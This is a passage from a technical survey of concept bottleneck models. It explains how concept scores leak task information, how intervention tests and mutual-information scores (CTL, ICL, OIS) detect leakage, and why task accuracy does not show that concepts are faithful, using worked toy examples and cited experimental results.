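| Independent CBM | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle (true concepts) | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model had a lower error than the oracle on every concept, in one case 0.44 compared with 0.80. Removing nine of the ten concepts barely increased its error, which stayed close to the 0.441 that Koh and colleagues reported for a standard network with no bottleneck. The output is a single grade, so one real-valued unit can hold an estimate of the grade itself, whatever the unit is called. Margeloiu and colleagues do not report how accurately these one-concept models predicted their concept, so some of the gain may have come from predicting the concept less accurately, unlike in the coin example.

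*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage by this kind of comparison, as the amount by which a model's task accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. A surplus is good evidence of leakage in a model without a side channel, but the absence of a surplus is only weak evidence against it. With all ten concepts (the last column), the joint model's error is far above the oracle's because it makes mistakes when estimating the concepts from the picture. Leakage could be making up for some of those mistakes without producing a surplus.

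The sequential models also beat the oracle slightly, by 0.02 to 0.09 on nine concepts out of ten. Margeloiu and colleagues treated this as roughly equal performance. They explained it by the sequential encoder's lack of incentive to learn about the output, but an encoder can leak without that incentive.

### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with an experiment on classifying handwritten digits as odd or even. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and test pictures. The true value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every picture, so a predictor that used only these values could do no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

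In an experiment that used sequential training and passed the concepts to the label predictor as probabilities, the predictor was right 69% of the time. Because the encoder never received any task error, no choice of $\lambda$ could have prevented this leakage.

The extra information comes from how a classifier computes a score. In its last step, a typical encoder takes a list of features $h(x)$ and computes the logit

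$$\ell(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b.$$

The logit $\ell(x)$ is proportional to the input's signed distance from the decision boundary in feature space, which is $\ell(x)/\lVert w \rVert$. The boundary is where $\ell(x) = 0$. Converting the logit to a probability compresses the scale but preserves the order, so the probability still reflects how far the input is from the boundary. Anything that varies along the direction of $w$, which is perpendicular to the boundary, therefore affects the score.

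For example, suppose a warehouse camera system uses the concept "heavy", meaning over 10 kg, and its encoder has learned to output a logit equal to half the number of kilograms above 10. A 12 kg parcel gets a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.73, and a 16 kg parcel gets a logit of 3 and a probability of 0.95. Both parcels are heavy, so the true concept has the same value for each. But a label predictor that has to decide whether a parcel is safe on a shelf rated for 15 kg can do so from the probability, because it rises with weight. More training on the concept pushes both probabilities towards 1, but they reach it only at an infinite logit, so some difference remains whenever training stops.

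In the digit experiment, the encoder had learned to predict "no" for every picture, but its scores varied slightly with the digit's shape. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with a picture's position along the direction in which the pictures vary most, and the "is a 5" score behaved similarly. That position alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a variant of the digit experiment and got 67.3% accuracy with probabilities and 50.5% with thresholded values. They also built, in effect, a trained version of the two coins. Their data are four clusters of points on a plane, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters, and the label alternates from one cluster to the next, so the concept does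 not help to predict the label. They trained an encoder on the concept alone. A simple classifier that compares each score with its nearest neighbours then recovered the label 85.6% of the time, against 49.5% from the thresholded values. It could do this because the four clusters lay at different distances from the boundary and the encoder's scores kept them apart.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can reveal more than its concept. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, one of the two labels occurs only where the concept is impossible to determine. A score near 0.5 therefore identifies that label, and accuracy is 99.7% with probabilities but 51.9% with thresholded values. Similarly, a warehouse model's "person" score might hover around 0.5 only at night, and the label predictor could use this to detect that it is night. Lockhart and colleagues regard this as a legitimate use of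 uncertainty and want to keep it. It is still leakage under the mutual-information definitions, because the true concept carries no information about whether it is night.

The amount of leakage depends partly on design choices unrelated to the meaning of the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues made a small dataset in which the true concepts predicted the label 74.5% of the time. A sequential model that passed on its raw outputs reached 95.9%, and one that passed them through $\sigma$ first reached 89.5%. Neither number measures how relevant the concepts are to the task. Thresholding stopped the leak in the cluster and digit experiments above, though Mahinpei and colleagues found that even random hard concepts carry more information than one would expect when there are enough of them.

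### A missing concept

Leakage is more likely when the named concepts do not fully describe the task, as Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Mahinpei and colleagues tested an extreme case where one of three equally important concepts was missing.

In one experiment, each example consisted of three independent random numbers, and the task was to predict whether at least two of them were positive. The model's input was seven scrambled features computed from the numbers. Its concept layer had one unit for whether the first number was positive and one for whether the second was, but none for the third.

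The best possible accuracy from the two true concepts alone is 75%. If both are positive, the answer is "yes", and if both are negative, it is "no". In the remaining half of the cases, the answer depends entirely on the third number, so one can only guess. The paper's appendix puts the ceiling at about 83%, but its own network with the true concepts got 75%. The best possible AUC (also called AUROC) is 0.875, and that network got exactly 0.875. The jointly trained CBM got an AUC of 0.999.

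Both of its units had encoded part of the missing concept. Each predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, where a unit without leakage would score 0.5. Each still predicted its own concept with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, so an engineer who checked only the two named concepts would have seen little wrong.

Two obvious remedies did not work well. The researchers first tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10. At 0.1 and below, the model stayed far above the ceiling. Large values significantly reduced its accuracy, as must happen if the model relies on only two concepts. The researchers also added a third, unnamed unit to the layer, hoping it would encode the missing concept. It did so in only some runs, and the two named units still predicted the third number with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

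Supplying the missing concept helped more but did not eliminate leakage either. With all three concepts named and labelled, each unit predicted its own concept almost perfectly but also predicted each of the others with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67, even though the three concepts are independent.

### Separately trained models can leak alike

An encoder could in principle leak information through its concepts in any code, but an informal experiment on bird photographs suggests that training runs don't each end up with a different one. The researcher used each picture's own attribute labels instead of the majority-vote labels for its species, which makes the task harder and leaves more to gain from leaking. Joint models classified the species correctly in about 70% of test pictures, and sequential models in about 40%.

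The researcher then trained two joint models separately. Both started from the same pretrained image network, but their concept layers and label predictors had different random initial values. When the second model's label predictor received the first model's concept scores, it could use most of the extra information in them. Partway through training, the researcher began randomly swapping the two models' scores half of the time, and the accuracy curves hardly changed.

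So the leaked content was not an arbitrary code. Some of it seems to have used the concepts in their normal sense, because label predictors from sequential training did better on the joint encoders' scores, which they had never trained on, than on their own encoder's scores. A joint encoder might raise the score for "black wings" when the wings are out of sight but the bird otherwise looks like a crow. The leak was also concentrated in attributes that are nearly always absent, though the strength of this pattern varied a good deal between runs. One possible reason, as in the coin example, is that a score that is usually about 0.01 can move to 0.02 while barely raising the concept loss.

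The common code most likely comes from the pretrained network, whose features both models inherited. Models trained from scratch did not share their leaks, but they were also much less accurate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Models with very different values of $\lambda$ also did not share their leaks.

This means that agreement between two models is weak evidence that their concepts are free of leakage, at least if both models started from the same pretrained network. Training label predictors on scores from two different encoders did not remove the leakage either. These predictors had the same trade-off between accuracy and faithful use of the concepts as ordinary joint models. A small network could identify which encoder had produced a given list of scores between 82% and 98% of the time, so a label predictor could learn to interpret scores from both.

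## Detecting leakage by intervention and by information measures

Researchers can test for leakage by intervening, which means overwriting a predicted concept with a chosen value and recomputing the output. Overwriting removes any extra information the predicted value carried, so a label predictor that relied on it should get worse. This test is more direct than comparing two models, which will not expose a leak that both share. Researchers can also estimate how much information a predicted concept carries and compare that with how much the true concept carries.

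### How an intervention works

Suppose a person is standing half behind a pallet, and the warehouse encoder gives "person" a probability of 0.2. A worker notices the mistake and replaces 0.2 with 1. The other concepts keep their predicted values, and the label predictor runs again on the edited list. The encoder does not run again. If $S$ is the set of concepts that the worker corrects, the new output is

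$$\hat y^{(S)} = f(\hat c^{(S)}), \qquad \hat c^{(S)}_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if } i \in S,\\ \hat c_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In most experiments there is no worker, and researchers copy in the recorded labels instead.

Logits are harder to overwrite. Koh and colleagues set them to the 95th percentile for "present" and the 5th for "absent", which can give the wrong value for a rare concept. If a person is in the aisle in only 2% of frames, a good encoder gives those frames its highest logits, so the 95th percentile is the logit of an empty aisle. A worker who reports a person would then enter a value that the label predictor has learned to associate with an empty aisle. Taking the percentile only over frames with a person would avoid the problem.

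### Correcting x-rays and birds

On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used a validation set to choose an order for the ten concepts, then corrected them in that order. Correcting the first two cut the error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

The independently trained model benefited most from corrections. It was slightly worse than the others without them, but it had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct. Unlike the label predictors in the sequential and joint models, its label predictor was trained on true concept values, so the corrected values matched its training inputs.

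Supplying the true concepts slightly increased the error of one joint model. Koh and colleagues had trained it with $\lambda = 0.01$ instead of 1, so the concept labels had little influence on its encoder.

Corrections can also help little for reasons other than leakage. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network in the label predictor with a linear formula, corrections helped less, even in the independent model. Leakage cannot explain the independent model's result, because its label predictor never saw the encoder's outputs during training. Koh and colleagues did not explain the result, but perhaps the grade is not a linear function of the concepts, which would matter more once the concept values are accurate.

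On the bird data, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, so that one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, partly because they chose the groups in random order. The independently trained model again did best. They suspected that the percentile rule limited the other models' improvement. In support of this, a joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections than one that passed on logits.

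The bird gains are also optimistic, since the "true" values are the majority-vote attributes of the species, so a correction partly reveals the species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that such a list of attributes can be used to look up the species. When they trained classifiers on the attributes that annotators had recorded for each individual picture, the best one identified the species correctly only 37.5% of the time.

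### What a fall in accuracy shows

The two-door example, with its leaky scores and its rule "sum above 1.25", shows how a correct value can do harm. Here is what happens to the sum when someone supplies true values:

| Door A | Door B | Correct output | Leaky scores | True value for A | True values for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | no | 0.2, no | 0.1, no | 0, no |
| closed | open | yes | 1.3, yes | 0.9, no | 1, no |
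| open | closed | yes | 1.3, yes | 1.4, yes | 1, no |
| open | open | no | 1.2, no | 1.6, yes | 2, yes |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% when a person replaces one concept score with its true value, and to 25% when they replace both. Every score was already on the correct side of 0.5, so the true values matched the model's concept predictions.

Some of this loss is the fault of the linear rule, which could never get all four cases right from true values. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore define an intervention score,

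$$S_{int} = a_{ref} - a_{int}.$$

Here $a_{int}$ is the model's task accuracy after someone supplies every true concept, and $a_{ref}$ is the accuracy of the same kind of label predictor trained on true concepts. The best linear rule for the doors gets three out of four cases right, so $S_{int} = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$.

This score can miss a leak that the raw fall in accuracy reveals. In the two-coin example, supplying the true concept cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. But the concept is useless for the task, so the reference accuracy is also 50% and $S_{int}$ is zero.

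Parisini and colleagues describe poor intervention performance as a test for leakage with perfect specificity and poor sensitivity, meaning that a CBM that fails the test has always leaked, but one that passes may have leaked too. The argument for specificity is that the label predictor of a CBM receives only concept values as input. If it works with predicted concepts and fails with true ones, it must have learned to use information in the predicted values besides the concepts themselves.

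A failed intervention test proves leakage only if the label predictor can handle the values that someone writes in. Suppose an encoder always outputs 0.3 for "absent" and 0.7 for "present". These scores carry exactly the same information as the true concept, so there is no leakage, but a label predictor that has seen only 0.3 and 0.7 might behave oddly at 0 and 1. This problem is hardest to rule out with logits.

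A model can leak and still perform well under intervention, because its label predictor can receive leaked information and also handle true values correctly. Suppose the output is "yes" only when both doors are open. The score for an open door is 0.95 if the other door is open and 0.8 if it is closed, and the score for a closed door is always 0.1. The rule "sum above 1.5" gives the right output from these scores, from the true values and from any mixture of the two. Intervening therefore exposes no errors, even though the score for door A, when that door is open, reveals whether door B is open. The test is even weaker for models that use concept vectors, because severely leaky ones can respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga regards this as a reason to accept some leakage.

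A test that corrects every concept also provides little evidence about correcting only a few, as a busy person would. Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set $S$ of concepts as $\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$, where $R_S$ is the average task loss after correcting $S$ and $R_\varnothing$ is the loss with no corrections. They found that training a model to do well after full correction reduced the harm from full correction but did not reliably prevent harm from partial correction. No one can test every subset, because 112 concepts have $2^{112}$ of them.

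### Scores for task and inter-concept leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned the two forms of leakage into scores between 0 and 1. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept $i$ is the extra information that its predicted value carries about the correct output, as a share of the output's entropy:

$$\Delta_i = I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y), \qquad \mathrm{CTL}_i = \begin{cases} \Delta_i / H(y) & \text{if } \Delta_i > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

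The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares how strongly two predicted concepts are related with how strongly the true ones are:

$$r(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}, \qquad \mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; r(\hat c_i,\hat c_j) - r(c_i,c_j)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the information that two variables share, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies.

A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. A negative difference counts as zero, because it means the model has learned the concept poorly.

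In the two-coin example, the predicted concept carries 1 bit of information about the label, the true concept carries 0 bits, and the label's entropy is 1 bit. CTL is therefore $(1-0)/1 = 1$, the highest possible value, although concept accuracy is 100% and $S_{int}$ is zero.

The first door example gets the highest value on both leakage measures. Each leaky concept score takes a different value in each of the four cases, so either score determines the output and the state of both doors. The two concept scores have 2 bits of mutual information, equal to the entropy of each, whereas the true concepts have none.

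### Equal accuracy, different leakage

Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of models with almost the same accuracy but different responses to intervention, to show that ordinary accuracy can miss leakage. The tasks were a version of Mahinpei and colleagues' three-number problem, pictures of flat shapes (dSprites) and pictures of coloured solid objects (3dshapes).

| Task | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | $S_{int}$ |
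|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | probabilities, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| | logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| | logits, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | probabilities, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both 3dshapes models had concept and task accuracies of 1.000. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, one model's task accuracy did not change and the other's fell by 0.674, to about a third. Concept and task accuracy without this intervention could not have distinguished the models. CTL and ICL distinguished the models in all three pairs. The researchers selected these pairs, so the results show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

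Next they trained many models per dataset, with different values of $\lambda$ and with either probabilities or logits, and correlated each leakage score with $S_{int}$. Across eight dataset versions, the correlation for CTL ranged from 0.49 on photographs of skin lesions to 0.84 on 3dshapes. At 0.49, CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in $S_{int}$.

Even a perfect leakage measure would not correlate perfectly with $S_{int}$, because leaky models can pass the intervention test. Comparing the two is still useful because the intervention test is the only available check on whether the label predictor depends on leaked information.

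The scores can also help locate the cause of a leak. Parisini and colleagues count a model as leakier than another if one of its scores is clearly higher and the other is no lower. By this rule, removing concepts from the training labels increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear label predictor for a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9.

### The older impurity scores

An earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), uses small neural networks to predict each true concept from the predicted value of every other concept. It compares their performance with that of networks given the true values instead. The score measures leakage between concepts but not leakage about the task.

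Parisini and colleagues found two further problems with the OIS. It was well above zero for models with hard concepts and independent training. They treat these models as free of leakage by construction, although Mahinpei and colleagues' results with many random hard concepts make that assumption a little doubtful. The OIS also varied so much when they recomputed it on the same model that they often could not use it to distinguish two models. Its correlation with $S_{int}$ ranged from −0.06 to 0.82 and was lower than that of CTL on every dataset. ICL is less clearly an improvement, because its correlation was slightly lower than that of the OIS on three of the eight datasets.

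The related Niche Impurity Score measures information about a concept in groups of other predicted concepts. It did worse, as it was very high for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose.

### What the new scores miss

CTL examines one concept at a time, so it misses information that only a combination of concepts reveals. Suppose the last digit of one concept's score records a random coin toss that is visible in the picture, and the last digit of another's records whether the label matches that toss. The two digits together determine the label, but neither carries information about it alone and the two are unrelated, so CTL and ICL are both zero. Training may rarely produce such an exact code, but a model with 112 concepts has many ways to spread small amounts of information across their scores.

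Both scores also miss information that relates to neither the correct output nor a named concept. If the robot should stop for every person, a "person" score that varies with clothing predicts the correct output no better than the true concept does. Its CTL is zero, and so is its ICL if no named concept relates to clothing. The label predictor can still respond wrongly to this variation and cause the robot to drive into someone in a grey coat.

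In the coin example one can calculate mutual information by counting cases, but a trained model produces continuous scores, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample. Parisini and colleagues used a method based on the distance from each data point to its three nearest neighbours. The method's bias depends on the number of dimensions, so they could not subtract the information in the true concept, which is a single number, from the information in a concept vector of 16 numbers. They could only compare vector models with each other.

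ICL has another difficulty because it divides by the entropy of the predicted concepts. When these are continuous scores, their entropy has no fixed finite value, and estimates of it depend on the method and the amount of data. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* also uses a slightly different formula for ICL. Two models' ICL scores can therefore be meaningfully compared only if the same procedure produced both.

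Makonnen and colleagues avoid some of this by measuring the whole layer at once with two classifiers. One classifier, $q_b$, predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other, $q_a$, from the true and predicted concepts together. The average improvement in log loss on $N$ test examples estimates the leakage:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{q_a(y_n \mid \hat c_n, c_n)}{q_b(y_n \mid c_n)}.$$

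This would catch the code that two scores share. But neither classifier is ideal, so with enough test data each one's log loss exceeds the true entropy. Suppose the true leakage is 0.10 nats, $q_b$'s loss is 0.05 nats too high, and $q_a$'s is 0.20 nats too high because it has more inputs to overfit. The estimate is then $0.10 + 0.05 - 0.20 = -0.05$. Leakage can't be negative, so this error is easy to notice, but it wouldn't be if the estimate were too low and still positive.

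Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial concept scores with 30 levels of built-in leakage. The estimates mostly fell as the built-in leakage fell, but more steadily with some classifiers than with others. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative estimates. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, the estimates fell as $\lambda$ rose. The method can probably rank models by leakage, given enough data, but an estimate near zero is weak evidence that a model does not leak.

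### A low score for unused concepts

A leakage score can also be low because the concepts play no part in the output. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives an example. Its benchmark consists of pictures of cartoon robots of two types, where a known rule determines the type from body parts such as the feet, ears and mouth. In one version, the concept list names six kinds of feet, but 40% of the test robots have some other kind. Four designs trained on this list got the following scores, each from a single training run:

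| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (a vector per concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM (a distribution per concept) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Until somebody intervenes, the energy-based model predicts the robot's type from its encoding of the picture, not from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore don't need to carry much extra information, so the model appears almost free of leakage. A leakage score is informative only for the values the model uses to compute its output.

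The same mistake is possible with concept embedding models, whose label predictor uses vectors while people read probabilities. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision lowered CTL and ICL for the probabilities, but the vectors carried more information about other concepts. An engineer who measured only the probabilities would have wrongly concluded that leakage was decreasing.

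*Measuring What Matters* also includes a useful control for interventions, which is to supply the model's own predictions, rounded to yes or no. No concept changes its answer, so any loss of accuracy comes from the overwriting itself. Here are the changes in accuracy on the robots that received an intervention, in percentage points:

| Model and concepts | Own rounded answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
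| Ordinary CBM, concepts from the true rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embedding model, concepts from the true rule | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| CBM with concept labels from CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |

The concept embedding model improved when given the true concept answers, so it would have passed an ordinary intervention test. But it lost 16.4 points when its own answers were rounded, so it relied on information that rounding removed. Some of that information may have been legitimate uncertainty about the concepts, since rounding turns a 0.55 into a plain "yes".

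In the CBM with CLIP labels, overwriting accounts for most of the loss. *Measuring What Matters* attributes this to leakage, but that model's interventions also use the 5th and 95th percentiles, so part of the loss may come from pushing moderate scores to extremes. The control also misses any leakage that remains in the rounded answers.

The loss in accuracy can be large on real photographs too. On images of 25 bird species, a CBM with CLIP-based concepts was right 84.8% of the time, but correcting all its concepts reduced this to 44.5%. In a CBM trained on human labels, the same intervention raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%. Both results come from one training run.

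### Do people supply correct concepts?

An engineer can test for leakage using recorded labels, without a human corrector. But repairing a model's mistakes during use depends on people supplying correct values, and in nearly all the experiments above, those values are assumed to be correct.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 705 members of the public. In one study participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they told two species of sparrow apart. In each study, one group could change any of the model's six concepts and see the new prediction before giving their own answer.

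| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a concept the model had wrong | 22% | 33% |
| Changed a concept the model had right | 9% | 5% |
| Never changed any concept | 36% | 35% |
| Own accuracy on items where they made a change | 82% | 88% |
| Own accuracy on items where they made none | 83% | 79% |

People were more likely to change a wrong concept than a right one, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. Because most predicted concepts are right, even a low rate of mistaken changes can add more errors than the repairs remove. If the model gets 10 of 100 concepts wrong, people would make about 2 repairs and 8 new errors at the email rates, and about 3 repairs and 4 or 5 new errors at the sparrow rates. At these rates, changes reduce the number of errors only if the model gets more than about 29% of the email concepts or 13% of the sparrow concepts wrong.

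These figures may be too pessimistic, because some participants were probably trying out changes to see what the model would do. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", are partly a matter of opinion. The sparrow concepts were clearer, and participants did better on the sparrow items where they intervened. However, the keener participants may have been the ones who intervened. Radiologists working with familiar concepts might do better than members of the public. Still, the study does not support the assumption that people reliably supply correct concepts.

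Correcting more concepts can also lower accuracy when the corrections are imperfect. *Measuring What Matters* simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. With the concepts from the true rule, the ordinary CBM's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% when this expert corrected at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% when the expert could correct them all. With perfect answers, it reached 92.0%.

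## Why accuracy does not show that a concept means what its name says

Correcting a concept helps only if the variable represents the property it is named after. A predicted concept is faithful if it tracks that property on the data where the model is used, and it can be unfaithful without leaking. Suppose the warehouse encoder outputs 1 when it detects a yellow vest and 0 otherwise, and the engineers call this variable "person". The variable carries no information about the task beyond what the true concept carries, so it does not leak, but it is unfaithful because it is 0 for the visitor in the grey coat.

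Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a faithful readout as one that minimises the expected concept error on data from the task itself. They compared four sets of concept readouts. The only set without concept errors scored 0.56 on a leakage measure, while the three with substantial errors scored between 0.41 and 0.49, so the most faithful readouts leaked the most. (Usage varies. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reserves the word "faithful" for models that detect their concepts accurately and also do not leak.)

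### Random concepts can give high task accuracy

Schmalwasser and colleagues built post-hoc CBMs with meaningless concepts. They froze an image network, drew random directions in its activation space, and used the projections onto these directions as concept values. They trained only the sparse linear label predictor on top.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Named concepts from an annotated picture collection, a database of general knowledge and a language model did only slightly better than the same number of random directions. The results were similar on CIFAR-10, the bird photographs and a synthetic dataset.

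A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network describes each picture with three activations, and the third is always the sum of the first two. For one picture they are 1, 2 and 3. Somebody picks two arbitrary formulas and names the results "striped" and "furry":

$$\text{striped} = a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 6, \qquad \text{furry} = a_1 - a_2 + 2a_3 = 5.$$

Because $a_3 = a_1 + a_2$, these are two equations with two unknowns, $2a_1 + 2a_2 = 6$ and $3a_1 + a_2 = 5$, and their only solution is $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 2$. A label predictor can therefore recover all three activations from "striped" and "furry" and then classify the picture exactly as the original network would.

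The general argument is the same. Suppose the $d$ activations vary in only $m$ independent directions, so that $a = Uz$, where $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers and $U$ is a fixed matrix. A random matrix $P$ turns the activations into $K$ readings, $r = Pa = PUz$. If $K$ is at least $m$, then with probability 1 these equations determine $z$, and

$$a = U(PU)^{+} r,$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, which solves such a system of equations. If the original network classified pictures with a matrix $W$, the label predictor can use $W U (PU)^{+}$. That is a single matrix, so even a linear label predictor is flexible enough.

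This argument needs only $m$ concept vectors, not one for each activation, and $m$ may be far smaller than $d$. Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than a flat one, in which case recovering them may take a nonlinear predictor. Even then, a theorem about random projections of such surfaces suggests that the number of readings needed grows in proportion to $m$ but only logarithmically with $d$.

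At least when there are many concepts, high task accuracy is therefore expected whether or not the named concepts are meaningful. This does not prove that the concepts were meaningless, or that trained label predictors reconstruct the activations, although a separate linear decoder did reconstruct them better as $K$ grew. If a few named concepts clearly outperform a few random directions, they carry useful information, but their names could still be wrong.

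### Concept examples from a different setting

A post-hoc CBM usually learns its concepts from pictures collected for another purpose. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the effect of this with synthetic pictures of objects that differ in shape, colour and texture. The task was to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes, using concepts such as "red" and "striped".

Two label predictors received the concept values. One was trained on those values in the usual way. The other was a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right but cannot adapt to wrong ones.

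| Pictures used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on similar pictures | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, trained predictor | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different, such as abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

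The last row is the worrying one. A test on held-out pictures of the same kind gives 98%, the finished classifier makes no mistakes, and yet the concepts are so unreliable that the correct rule fails on about four pictures in five. (In the second row, the learned directions were nearly identical to the right ones, so perhaps only the thresholds were off.)

A bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models that move from one kind of data to another, describes what can go wrong:

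$$J_{task} \;\le\; J_{aux} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d + \Omega + \lambda_{ideal}.$$

The left side is the readout's average absolute error on the task's pictures, which is what the engineer wants to know. The terms on the right are:

- $J_{aux}$, the same error on the pictures used to learn the concept. An ordinary held-out test estimates it.
- $\hat d$, a measure of how different the two sets of pictures are. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the sets apart from their activations and computed $\hat d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is its error rate. If it can only guess, $\hat d$ is 0, and if it is always right, $\hat d$ is 2.
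- $\Omega$, an allowance for having only a finite sample. It depends on the amount of data, the flexibility of the readout and the confidence required.
- $\lambda_{ideal}$, the combined error on both sets of the best single readout for the two together.

Suppose a probe for "person" has an error of 0.02 on its own test frames. If a classifier confuses test frames with working frames 40% of the time, then $\hat d = 0.4$ and the first two terms add up to 0.22. If it confuses them 10% of the time, they add up to 0.82, which guarantees almost nothing. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing sources of concept examples than for showing that any one of them is good enough.

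Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $\lambda_{ideal}$ as negligible because they assume a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of pictures changes but the correct label for each picture does not. This assumption guarantees that one correct labelling rule exists, but a linear readout of frozen activations may not be able to express it. $\lambda_{ideal}$ could therefore still be large, and measuring it requires concept labels from the task.

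The measure correlated strongly with the actual change in concept error, at above 0.9 on the synthetic pictures and above 0.85 in a comparison of the bird photographs with a general collection of annotated pictures. An engineer can compute it without labelling any of the task's pictures.

### Labels with systematic errors

A vision-language model such as CLIP can label the task's own pictures, so pictures from another dataset aren't needed. But some of the labels will be wrong, and the pattern of these mistakes matters more than how many there are.

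Let $c$ be the true label, $\tilde c$ the machine-made one and $\hat c$ the output of a linear readout with a standard loss. Training on the machine-made labels stops when the remaining errors are uncorrelated with every activation $a_j$, that is, when $\mathbb{E}[(\hat c - \tilde c)\,a_j] = 0$. The slope of the true loss at that point is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat c - c)\,a_j] = \mathbb{E}[(\hat c - \tilde c)\,a_j] + \mathbb{E}[(\tilde c - c)\,a_j] = \mathbb{E}[(\tilde c - c)\,a_j].$$

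So the readout is also the best one for the true labels only if the labelling mistakes are uncorrelated with the activations. For example, if CLIP misses people in grey coats and some activation responds to grey coats, the readout learns to miss them too.

Labels flipped at random do not quite meet this condition for harmless mistakes, although the researchers say that random mistakes do. A flip always turns "yes" into "no" or "no" into "yes", so the mistakes are correlated with the concept and with any activation that predicts it. They pull the scores towards 0.5, usually without moving them across it, so they damage the probabilities more than the yes-or-no answers.

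The results on the synthetic pictures fit this account:

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, trained predictor | Task accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image network | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts | 85% | 100% | 4% |

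The last row shows that concept accuracy can mislead as well. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a readout that rarely marks a concept as present can reach 85% concept accuracy even though the fixed rule does barely better than guessing with it. The failure may be milder on other data, because these simple shapes on a white background are very unlike the photographs that such detectors are trained on.

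Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking label sources by the average correlation between the sources' mistakes and the activations. Grounding DINO ranks best because it has the lowest correlation, 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But Grounding DINO did worst with the fixed rule, so the ranking is a poor guide on its own.

Ordinary probes also go wrong if their labelled examples come from another setting or have systematic errors. The encoder of a CBM trained from scratch has the same problems, and it may reproduce a labeller's mistakes even more closely because all its layers can adapt to them. The problem with random directions is specific to bottlenecks because it arises when a trained label predictor compensates for bad concepts, whereas engineers normally score a probe on the concept itself.

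### Reasoning shortcuts

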